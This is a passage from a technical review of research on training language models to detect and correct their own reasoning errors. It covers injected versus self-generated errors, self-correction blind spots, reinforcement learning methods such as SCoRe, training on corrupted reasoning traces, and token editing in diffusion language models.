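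Using random sampling instead of greedy decoding did not help much. Neither did giving the marker and the correct step up to twice the weight in the loss, which was tested with Qwen on multiplication.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned two separate mechanisms, one that calculates a step and one that checks it, without learning to use the result of the check to change the calculation. They did not look for these mechanisms inside the models.

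Other researchers have also found that it is easier to teach a model to attempt corrections than to make them successfully. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic answers that start off-topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly, with the off-topic part masked. The model tried to correct itself more often when the training data contained more of these answers, but the share of successful corrections did not rise. The test may have been too hard, though, because the researchers kept pushing the model's internal state off-topic while it tried to recover.

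*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four models with no special training in correction failed to correct their errors mainly because they did not detect them as they wrote. Even when the researchers pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

### Why covering the same wrong answers is not enough

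Wu and colleagues tested the simplest explanation for the drop, that the program injected the wrong errors, and found little support for it in multiplication. They collected 100 faulty solutions from each clean-trained model, went to the point just before the first mistake, and had the program generate 10,000 injected errors there. These included the model's exact wrong step in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma. For 70% of Qwen's mistakes, the program would produce that exact step more than 15% of the time. They do not report a similar check for Sudoku, where Qwen's detection rate fell furthest.

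The program could produce nearly all of the models' wrong answers, but it did not put them at the same steps. It chose steps at random, so most of its errors fell on steps that a competent model would get right. A model's own errors occur at the steps where its calculation favours the wrong answer.

This matters because a model can detect nearly all injected errors by redoing the step and comparing the results. Suppose it reads 9872 + 86380 = 106252. If its own calculation gives 96252, the two differ, so it can write the marker and then its own answer. But if its own calculation also gives 106252, the text looks right. Even if something else leads the model to write the marker, its next attempt is likely to be 106252 again. The protein models had the same difficulty with randomly drawn amino acids.

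A rough calculation shows that this strategy rarely fails during training. A four-digit multiplication takes seven steps, four multiplications and three additions. If Qwen gets 92% of the problems right and all steps are equally hard, it gets about 1.2% of steps wrong. Only about one injected error in 85 therefore falls on a step that Qwen would have got wrong anyway, and the program inserts the same wrong answer even less often. Redoing the step works for nearly all the other errors.

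Other ways of checking would catch the model's own errors too. One is to add up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit remains, and see whether the two sides of the sum still agree. In 9872 + 86380, the numbers reduce to 8 and 7, which add up to 15 and so reduce to 6. The correct answer, 96252, also reduces to 6, but 106252 reduces to 7, so it must be wrong. A model that had learned this check could reject a wrong answer that its own addition had produced. But it has little reason to learn such a check from errors injected at random places, because redoing the addition is almost always enough to catch them.

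This account fits Sudoku less well. Wu and colleagues added the task because checking a move is easier than finding one. For example, a model can see that a number is already in the same row without solving the puzzle. They expected training on errors to help more on Sudoku, and it did help accuracy more in two of the three models. But Qwen's detection rate was still only 8%. Some of the real errors may have been premature moves, which may even put the right number in the cell. These are harder to recognise because the model has to work out which other numbers could go there.

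Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training must either match the model's own errors almost exactly or give it much richer information about what to try next. They considered having language models write more natural errors, but in early trials those models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or produced implausible errors. Training on the model's own errors would have required an accurate checker for each step, which they thought would take up much of the resources they wanted to save by avoiding reinforcement learning.

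### A blind spot for the model's own text

A model may also leave an error uncorrected because of where it appears. Tsui measures this effect by how often the model still reaches the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A blind spot of 0% means that the error's position makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from the error in its own answer. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models not specially trained for long reasoning. The errors ranged from statements such as 1 + 1 = 3 to mistakes in long mathematical solutions, so missing knowledge cannot be the main reason the models failed to correct them.

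Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to the data used for fine-tuning after pretraining. The median answer in several common collections contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two collections written by reasoning models are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the test was mathematical and nearly all the traces were about other subjects.

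Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models. He averaged the difference between a model's internal states when the error was in its own answer and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting this average from the internal state while the model processed errors in its own answers made it correct more of them. The word "Wait" hardly changed the internal state in that direction, so it must work in some other way. The experiment supports the idea that models, at least those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, treat text differently depending on whose turn it belongs to.

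Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation, but it has serious flaws. They argue that the blind spot arises when a disturbance to the model's internal state grows as the text continues. They measure this growth with a number $\rho$ and say that there is a blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$. A correction marker is then supposed to work if its strength $\kappa$ exceeds

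$$\kappa^* = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When there is a blind spot, this threshold is zero or negative, so every marker with any effect should work. The proof also derives that $\kappa$ must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it. The theory treats an error in the model's answer as a disturbance but one in the user's message as ordinary text, whereas Tsui inserted both as ordinary text.

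The blind spot is much harder to demonstrate with real mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. He treats this as a lower limit on the share of these errors that the models knew enough to catch. So moving a real error into someone else's text usually doesn't help the model catch it. One would expect this if a model tends to err where its own calculation is wrong, since the calculation stays wrong whoever wrote the text.

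Tsui measured the 76% reduction on inserted errors. Wu and colleagues' models were also good at correcting inserted errors, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Why Google DeepMind turned to reinforcement learning

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had run into a similar difficulty in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They asked a model to solve a problem, told it that there might be an error, and asked it to try again. This is easier than correcting errors while writing, because the model doesn't have to decide when to look for a mistake.

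They began with supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own answers, pairing wrong answers to a problem with right ones. The table gives the results on 500 competition maths problems. The last row is SCoRe, the method they eventually developed, and the last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
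|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Supervised training mostly taught the model not to change right answers. When the data also included pairs of right answers, the second attempt never changed whether the answer was right. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then hardly change it.

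They also found that, as training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from before training but worse at correcting the first attempts it was now producing. A programming test showed the same pattern. The model trained on pairs repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe (60.6%). On its own programs, its second attempts were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than its first, whereas SCoRe's were 12.2 points more accurate.

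SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The errors are therefore always current. To prevent collapse, the first stage rewards a right second attempt while holding the first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

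Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Changing a wrong answer to a right one increases the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one reduces it by the same amount. Without this bonus, the gain between attempts on the maths problems fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points.

SCoRe's maths results show less improvement in fixing wrong answers than the overall figure suggests. Kumar and colleagues report that it improved self-correction by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4, but most of that came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe fixed wrong answers in 5.8% of problems, compared with 5.4% after supervised training on pairs. The programming results are better evidence that practice on current errors teaches a model to fix them.

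### Does training on a model's own errors solve the problem?

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already finished pretraining, so their results don't show whether injected errors would work better during pretraining. Even for fine-tuning, the mismatch between injected and real errors may not fully explain the results. If it did, supervised training on a model's own mistakes should work, but two studies from October 2026 found that it often doesn't. A similar question about random and self-generated errors has come up in research on models that edit their own text, including *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

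On-policy distillation is one way to train a model on its own mistakes. A small model, the student, writes a solution. A stronger model, the teacher, gives its probabilities for the next token at each point, and the student learns to match them. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 904 competition problems that the student often failed, using a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a main teacher with 4 billion. All eight training versions they count made the student less accurate, even though its predictions moved closer to the teacher's.

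The likely reason is that the teacher continues from the student's mistake. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this with a similar pair of models, on problems the teacher could usually solve by itself. As the teacher received more of the student's wrong solution to continue from, its accuracy fell from 82% to 29%, and the share of its answers that matched the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. *SCOPE* (2026) found a similar decline with a different teacher and student. Copying such a teacher can therefore train the student to continue from an error.

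The size of the damage that Yang and colleagues found is uncertain. Their main test had only 30 problems, and three repetitions of one version gave changes of −6.7, −20 and 0 points. The untouched student scored between 40% and 46.7% on different runs. They calculate that eight declines out of eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but this wrongly treats the results as independent. The versions share a test and a baseline, so one lucky baseline score would make them all look worse. The training program was not simply broken, because it also raised a weaker student from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems.

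In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained a student model on corrections to its own solutions. A strong model marked an error in the student's solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the student, which could also see a worked solution, then wrote a correction from that point. They kept only the corrections that reached the right answer. After training, the student was better at predicting corrections for new problems. But when it had to continue from an error without help, it did no better than after standard distillation, and slightly worse in this sample.

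The experiment used only 25 test questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it shows that a lower loss on corrections does not guarantee better recovery. Another test shows that a model can recover from an error without detecting it. With the worked solution in view, the teacher recovered from wrong beginnings 74.5% to 88.5% of the time, depending on its size. In a separate test, it recognised only 13% to 25.5% of wrong beginnings as wrong. It could apparently solve the problem again from the worked solution without finding the mistake.

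Two other studies had more success with a model's own errors. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher lists the student's errors, and the student rewrites its solution from the last error listed. The teacher then scores the new text using the list. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation. About two thirds of the gain remained when the student received only generic feedback instead of the list and the right answer. Knowing that there is an error may therefore help the student more than knowing what it is, although the student apparently still started rewriting at the place the teacher had found.

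In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used plain supervised fine-tuning. They cut a model's failed solutions in half, let the model continue each one several times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They then trained on these continuations, excluding the failed half from the loss. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 37.5% on the AIME 2025 competition after this training, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions and 30.0% before either kind of training. It also did slightly better on all six other tests.

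The gain over ordinary solutions is less than one problem out of 30, and correction may not explain it. Failed solutions come only from problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, so the recovery data probably contained harder problems than the ordinary data. Some of the failed halves may also have contained no error, because the mistake came later in the solution. Chen, Gao and colleagues also started from a model already trained on long reasoning traces full of corrections. They may have strengthened a skill it already had, whereas Wu and colleagues were trying to teach a new one.

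## Corrupted steps that are never corrected

If wrong steps alone improved a model as much as retry data does, the corrections would be unnecessary. Several research groups have trained models on worked solutions containing errors that are never corrected. Models tolerate a surprising number of these errors, and in one experiment, models trained on steps from unrelated problems did better than models trained on correct steps. But on school maths, training on uncorrected errors has not raised accuracy on longer problems, where retry data helped most.

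### Search logs from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes, each with a trace (the intermediate steps that come before the answer) and a correct path. The trace was the log of a run of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

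$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start to the cell and $h$ is the number of steps from there to the goal if there were no walls. The log lists a cell with both numbers each time A* adds it to the list of cells to explore or finishes with it.

In the swapped version of the data, each maze kept its own correct path but came with the log of a different maze. The log was correctly formatted, and nothing marked it as wrong. The table shows how many of 1,000 test mazes of each kind the models solved. Any legal path to the goal counted as a solution, even a roundabout one.

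| Training mazes | Trace | Same kind of maze | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| | Swapped | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

Swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones, or better. The largest gains came on caves, a kind of maze that neither training set contained. A second pair of runs on random walls, with different starting parameters, gave swapped traces a smaller lead on caves, 88% to 66%.

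Part of this lead may come from how hard it is to write a long search log. Across all the test mazes, the random-wall model with correct traces made format errors in 31% of its logs, compared with 4% for its swapped counterpart. Some models also reached the 32,000-token limit without giving an answer. A mistake in the log can cause a model that relies on it to go wrong, but the swapped model had no reason to rely on its log.

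Training on a mix of the two kinds of trace worked worse than training on either alone. In runs with 50,000 loop-free mazes, accuracy fell as more traces were swapped, to about 60% with three quarters swapped, then recovered when all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but it has more trouble using traces that are only sometimes right. Retry data also mixes right and wrong steps, but a marker shows which ones to ignore.

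The benefit disappeared when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes. It solved 99.7% of new mazes of that kind when trained on paths alone and 98.0% when trained with swapped traces. On caves, its accuracy was 61.5% with paths alone and 38.1% with swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because the swapped model far outperformed the untrained one, but training on paths alone accounts for that improvement.

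### The same test on school maths

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (September 2026) tested swapped traces on iGSM, the program-generated maths problems that Ye and colleagues used for retry data. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on new problems with up to 15 operations. In the swapped data, each problem had its own correct answer but another problem's worked solution. They also trained one model on answers alone, and others on solutions with the tokens of the opening sentences shuffled.

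| Worked solution in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

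The swapped model's 82% on familiar problems is less impressive than it looks, because a model trained on answers alone, without worked solutions, reached 88%. Most problems in that test are short, and both models solved nearly all of those with up to four operations. At 11 operations, the swapped model solved 30% and the answer-only model 49%. On problems longer than those in training, both scored close to the 15% they would get by always answering zero.

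Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did no harm. Early sentences often repeat numbers from the problem, so the model can probably read them there instead. Scrambling more of the solution destroys results that later steps need, and accuracy on long problems falls quickly.

A wrong step can also lead to the right answer by chance. The model trained on correct solutions took invalid steps in 32% of the 23-operation problems it answered correctly. In some of these solutions, it used the wrong quantity, but that quantity had the same value as the right one. In others, it later multiplied the wrong value by zero. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that a model corrected its errors. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every step.

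Puduppully and colleagues' results make the size of the gain from retry data somewhat less certain than the published figures suggest. They followed the published recipe for clean training, but their models solved only about 40% of the 23-operation problems when they required valid steps as well as a correct answer, whereas Ye and colleagues had reported 77%. Two runs of the same recipe differed by more than ten points in answer accuracy, which is not much less than the 16-point gain from retry data. That gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, because it appeared at all five injection rates.

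### Why mazes and maths gave different results

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the mazes and maths problems were unfamiliar in different ways. The new mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas the new maths problems needed more operations, each depending on earlier ones. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps while producing one token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down partial results and read them back, which it can't do if it has learned to write the solution to another problem instead.

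The traces also differ in function, since a search log includes many cells that turn out not to be on the path, whereas almost every line of an iGSM solution gives a value that a later line needs. The form of the answer may matter too. A path is a long list of moves, so a model can still work on the maze while writing it, but an iGSM answer is a single number. The form of the answer can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model trained from scratch on paths alone solved only 10% of the mazes.

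Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches only on models trained with correct traces. Accuracy fell from 68% at familiar lengths to 16% on the longest searches. They didn't run the same test on a swapped model, so it remains unclear whether irrelevant logs would have worked on longer searches. The closest substitute is mazes with long corridors, where the two loop-free models did about equally well.

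### Fine-tuning on wrong solutions

Pretrained models can often solve simple problems before fine-tuning, so training them on corrupted data mainly tests how easily training damages an existing skill.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on GSM8K's school maths problems. They sorted real mistakes from an earlier training run into six types, such as calculation errors, wrong operators and missing steps. A program then inserted one type of mistake into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything that followed. They varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100% and tested 361 versions of the data.

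Average accuracy fell steadily from 43.6% with no corruption to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The original model had solved 22% with a single attempt, so training on the fully corrupted data made it worse. All six types of corruption lowered accuracy, though numbers invented at random lowered it least. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, probably because they spoiled more of the solution.

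The final answer mattered more than the steps. Right steps with a wrong answer did the most damage, and wrong steps with the right answer did the least. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar effect when models read a worked solution before answering. An 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly 98.7% of the time when the steps were corrupted but the last line was right, and 35.3% when only the last line was wrong. Models may therefore appear to tolerate wrong steps partly because the solution still ends with the right answer, as it did in the swapped data.

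Errors confined to one step do much less harm. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned two models on 30,000 maths solutions and tested them on GSM8K. In the corrupted solutions, a program had either deleted one step or changed its number.

| Share of solutions corrupted | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
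| 0% | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 78.6% |
| 20% | 37.6% | 77.2% |
| 50% | 37.7% | 75.7% |

This corruption is mild because only about half of the altered solutions contained a wrong number, and the later steps still used the right value. The text therefore returned to the right value with no mention of the error, as it does when a program corrupts the context but leaves the targets clean. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), discussed in *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that models tolerate many isolated mistakes but are very sensitive to errors that spread to later steps.

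Two other studies used wrong solutions written by language models. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, collected 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems from a model with 4 billion parameters and separated the solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones. Fine-tuning models on only the wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the accuracy gain that came from fine-tuning on the right ones. The models trained on wrong solutions also improved on the training problems. One model's accuracy rose from 13% to 35% on problems for which it had been trained on only wrong answers.

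Chandra and colleagues found that a model's wrong solutions could be better training data than correct solutions written by people. They used 594 training problems from GSM8K. Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 40% after training on wrong solutions from a larger Gemma model, and 38% after training on the larger model's correct solutions. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 39%, 59% and 58%. These are the best scores from each training run, so they somewhat overstate performance.

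A solution with a wrong answer can still contain correct steps. When Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger Gemma model's wrong solutions, six had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with right answers were badly flawed. They then had the model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these and the model's correct solutions. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on competition maths fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed. When all were flawed, it scored 8%, below the 12% it scored before fine-tuning.

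Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The three models tested scored between 34% and 38% with correct solutions, and between 16% and 21% with wrong ones. Both sets of solutions came from the same larger model, so a difference in writing style is unlikely to explain the gap.

The difference between Misra and colleagues' steep decline and Yu and colleagues' small one is probably due to how regular the errors were. If every solution replaces addition with subtraction in the first equation, the error is a rule that a model can learn. A strong model's mistakes on hard problems are more varied and surrounded by valid steps, so a model trained on them has less of a wrong rule to copy. This would also explain why randomly invented numbers did the least damage.

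### What reinforcement learning restores

After fine-tuning, Misra and colleagues trained their models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem and received a reward for each one that matched the correct GSM8K answer.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to about 60% no matter how corrupted the earlier data had been. The worst starting point ended only 1.8 points below the 60.7% reached after fine-tuning on correct solutions. Accuracy before reinforcement learning was almost unrelated to accuracy after it. Without any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning reached only 35%, but eight very short examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, were enough to raise the final score to 69.3%.

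The model could hardly have learned arithmetic from these examples, but they showed it how to lay out its working and mark its answer. This directly affected the score because the test accepted answers only in one exact format. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning and discovers the reasoning during reinforcement learning. They tested only one small model on one dataset.

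Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without making its steps correct. In the maze experiments, it raised the loop-free swapped model's score from 83% to 99.5%, although none of that model's logs were valid. The model trained on correct logs of random-wall mazes rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. Training that rewards only the final answer does not specifically encourage a model to repair a wrong step if it can reach the answer another way.

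### How a model might benefit from wrong steps

Wrong steps may help because extra tokens give a model more computation, even if the text is meaningless. Puduppully and colleagues describe two earlier tests of this. Goyal and colleagues (2024) found gains from adding a special pause token in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced the reasoning with filler tokens. This worked on a problem whose parts a model can calculate in parallel, but the filler did not seem to substitute for step-by-step reasoning.

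Extra computation, which does not require self-correction, could explain why swapped logs helped in mazes. If it were also the reason for the gain from retry data, any filler should work as well as BACK. But at most of the injection rates, the models trained on retry data wrote few extra tokens. And in iGSM, giving the swapped solutions the same number of operations as the right ones made no difference.

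Another possibility is that the model learns how to break a problem into steps and keep going, and uses knowledge it already has to fill in those steps. Yu and colleagues call this the Behavioral Hypothesis. In support, they report that models trained only on problems they could already solve also improved on new ones.

A model that learned only the form of retry data would copy the layout, including the correction marker, but be no better at finding or fixing mistakes. The protein models behaved much like this, mostly writing the same amino acid again after the marker, and so did the fine-tuned models that flagged a wrong step and then repeated it. The maths models trained on retry data did not behave this way, since they retried most often where mistakes were most likely.

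Chandra and colleagues emphasise how close the training text is to what the model would write itself. At the start of fine-tuning, the loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct solutions. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on competition maths rose from 30% to 37%. By this account, a model should learn corrections more easily from errors that resemble its own. But the completely flawed solutions started with a loss of 0.59, almost as low as the correct ones, and were the worst training data. Closeness also can't explain the gains in models trained from scratch, which have no style of their own when training begins.

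### Can uncorrected errors explain the gains from retry data?

Corrupted steps that are never corrected probably explain very little of the gain from retry data on school maths. Scrambling the first tenth of each solution raised accuracy on 23-operation problems by two points, well within the variation between runs. Retry data with an injection rate of 0.1 raised it by 13 points. The comparison is imperfect because scrambling makes a few early sentences unreadable, whereas retry data contains readable wrong attempts throughout the solution.

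Liang and colleagues found a similar result on a symbolic task. They fine-tuned a model to apply three operations to a sequence of symbols and tested it on chains of seven. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.7% when they corrupted a fifth of the steps in the training text, a difference small enough to be chance.

Tolerance of wrong steps helps explain why masking them made so little difference to the accuracy of models trained on retry data, but not why those models outperformed models trained on clean text. To test directly whether BACK accounts for that advantage, an experimenter could keep Ye and colleagues' wrong attempts but remove BACK. The attempts break off before any calculation, so the program would also have to give each one a wrong value. None of these studies made that comparison.

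Some direct evidence suggests that corrections matter for self-correction. Tsui reduced models' blind spot for their own errors by fine-tuning on reasoning traces full of corrections, and he attributed much of that reduction to the error-correction content after a control run on the same data. The control was imperfect because the remaining text still ruled out wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Corrections are not always enough, however. In Qiu and Agarwal's small experiment, recovery got slightly worse, and comparison with a control that used the same wrong beginnings suggested that the corrections themselves were the cause.

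Uncorrected errors are a more plausible explanation for the protein results, since those models rarely repaired anything.

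## Models trained to edit text they have already written

Models that reason step by step correct injected errors far more often than real ones, but that doesn't prove training has to use a model's own errors. An ordinary language model can't take back a token, so researchers must infer its corrections from markers and second attempts. Some newer models can overwrite or delete what they have written. Researchers can count these models' revisions and compare training on random errors with training on the model's own. In the best such comparison, training on the model's own errors worked much better than training on random ones. But training a different kind of model on realistic errors taught it almost nothing.

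### Filling in blanks several at a time

Most of this work uses masked diffusion language models, which learn to restore hidden tokens. During training, a program picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a blank with probability $t$. The model reads what remains, $\tilde{x}$, and predicts the missing tokens. The loss for one text is

$$L = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{blanks}} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

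where $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$. Dividing by $t$ stops texts with many blanks from dominating the average.

To generate text, the model starts from a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, then runs again with those tokens in place, repeating this until no blanks are left. Filling several blanks per run saves time, but the model chooses each token in a run independently of the others. Given "___ is the capital of ___", it might write "Paris" in the first blank and "Italy" in the second, because each is likely by itself. In the standard design, the model can't change either word in later runs.

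Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) explain in *MemDLM* that these models also have exposure bias, because the tokens they can see in training always come from the true text.

One way to correct errors is to blank out doubtful tokens and have the model fill them in again with more of the text in view. This doesn't require training on errors, and *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that existing models can already revise their output this way. Training on errors is therefore useful only if it improves the text more than a second attempt would.

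### How LLaDA2.1 learns to overwrite tokens

In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe two diffusion models from the Chinese company Ant Group, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters, that can replace a token directly. They trained the models to do this, which they call token editing, during continued pretraining and again during fine-tuning.

The training program blanks out some tokens in a clean text, then replaces some of the remaining ones with random tokens from the vocabulary. The model has to predict the original token at every position. In the sum 39 + 36 = 75, the program might blank out 36 and replace 75 with "umbrella". The model should then predict 36 in the blank and 75 in place of "umbrella". It should also predict 39 where 39 already stands, which teaches it to leave correct tokens alone.

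This resembles the training with corrupted context and clean targets that reduced memorisation in left-to-right models. But LLaDA2.1 has to predict the right token at the position of the wrong one, and during generation it can replace the wrong token with its prediction.

At each run, the model finds its most probable token $v_i$ for every position and applies two rules:

- It fills a blank if the probability of $v_i$ is above a threshold $\tau_{\text{mask}}$.
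- It overwrites an existing token if $v_i$ is a different token and its probability is above a second threshold, $\tau_{\text{edit}}$.

The recommended settings for quality are 0.7 and 0.5. The model works on blocks of 32 tokens and normally edits only the current block. It overwrites a token when its confidence in another is high enough, without a separate step for detecting errors.

Bie and colleagues added editing mainly for speed. With a lower threshold for filling blanks, the model can write a rough draft quickly and repair it afterwards. In this fast mode, the larger model filled 5.9 tokens per run, compared with 3.1 for its predecessor, and averaged almost the same score on 33 benchmarks (72.3, compared with 72.4). In the slower quality mode, it scored 73.5. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of editing, because LLaDA2.1 also had a new stage of reinforcement learning.

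A better test let the same trained models go back and edit earlier blocks. This raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.7 for the larger model and from 57.6 to 58.2 for the smaller one, but reduced speed. Revising their own output evidently helped, although the errors in their pretraining and fine-tuning were mostly random. Reinforcement learning may have contributed, since it trained the models on text they had generated. Bie and colleagues note that drafts generated very quickly tend to "stutter", repeating short runs of words, and that editing removes only some of these repetitions.

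### Replacing random errors with the model's own guesses

Random tokens don't closely resemble the mistakes that LLaDA2.1 makes. A random token in a sum might be "umbrella", which is obviously wrong, whereas the model would more likely write a plausible wrong number, such as 65. An editor trained on random tokens also learns that a plausible token was almost certainly in the original text, because random replacement rarely inserts one.

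In *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, posted in June 2026, Lin Yao instead took the errors from the 16-billion-parameter model's own guesses. For each training text, the model first fills in some of the blanks with its most probable tokens. It then reads the result and has to predict the original text, so it must correct its wrong guesses and keep the right ones. The program still replaces 5% of the guesses with random tokens.

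Yao trained a small LoRA addition to the finished model on 50,000 English educational texts and left the editing procedure unchanged.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits per 100 tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMATH (Chinese primary-school maths) | 82.3% | 87.8% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.4% | 84.0% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.7% | 44.6% | 4.5 | 2.6 |
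| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The retrained model edited less on every test, so it did not gain accuracy by correcting itself more often. It seems to have learned when to leave text alone as well as how to repair it. In one CMATH problem, a bus covers 480 km in 8 hours, and the model must work out how far it would go in 24. The original model worked out the correct distance, 1,440 km, but answered 4,440 after 17 edits. The retrained model made 11 edits and answered 1,440. Another question was which dog breed besides the Newfoundland shares its name with a part of eastern Canada. The original model wrote 7,819 tokens, made 59 edits, and never settled on an answer. The retrained model answered "labrador" in a much shorter response with no edits.

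The gain on CMATH is too large to be due to chance, since the test has 1,098 problems. But the answers also became 55% longer, and the model needed two and a half times as many runs to write them, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The gain on PIQA is about 30 questions out of 1,838, which could be due to chance.

Yao's scores for the original model are also suspiciously low. Bie and colleagues report higher scores on all four tests for the same model in the same quality mode, including 95.0% on CMATH, and even the retrained model stayed below those scores. Differences in the prompts or in how the scoring program recognised answers could explain this. If so, the retrained model may partly have learned to give answers in a form the program could recognise.

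Yao acknowledges that the study also did not train a second model on the same texts for the same time but with random errors, which is the most important comparison here. The gains could therefore come from the extra training rather than from the kind of error. In *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), diffusion models trained both to fill blanks and to correct themselves outperformed ordinary ones that received twice as much training, which is some evidence against extra training as a general explanation. But that experiment compared models with and without correction training, so it does not show whether self-generated errors work better than random ones.

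### A detector trained on the model's own errors

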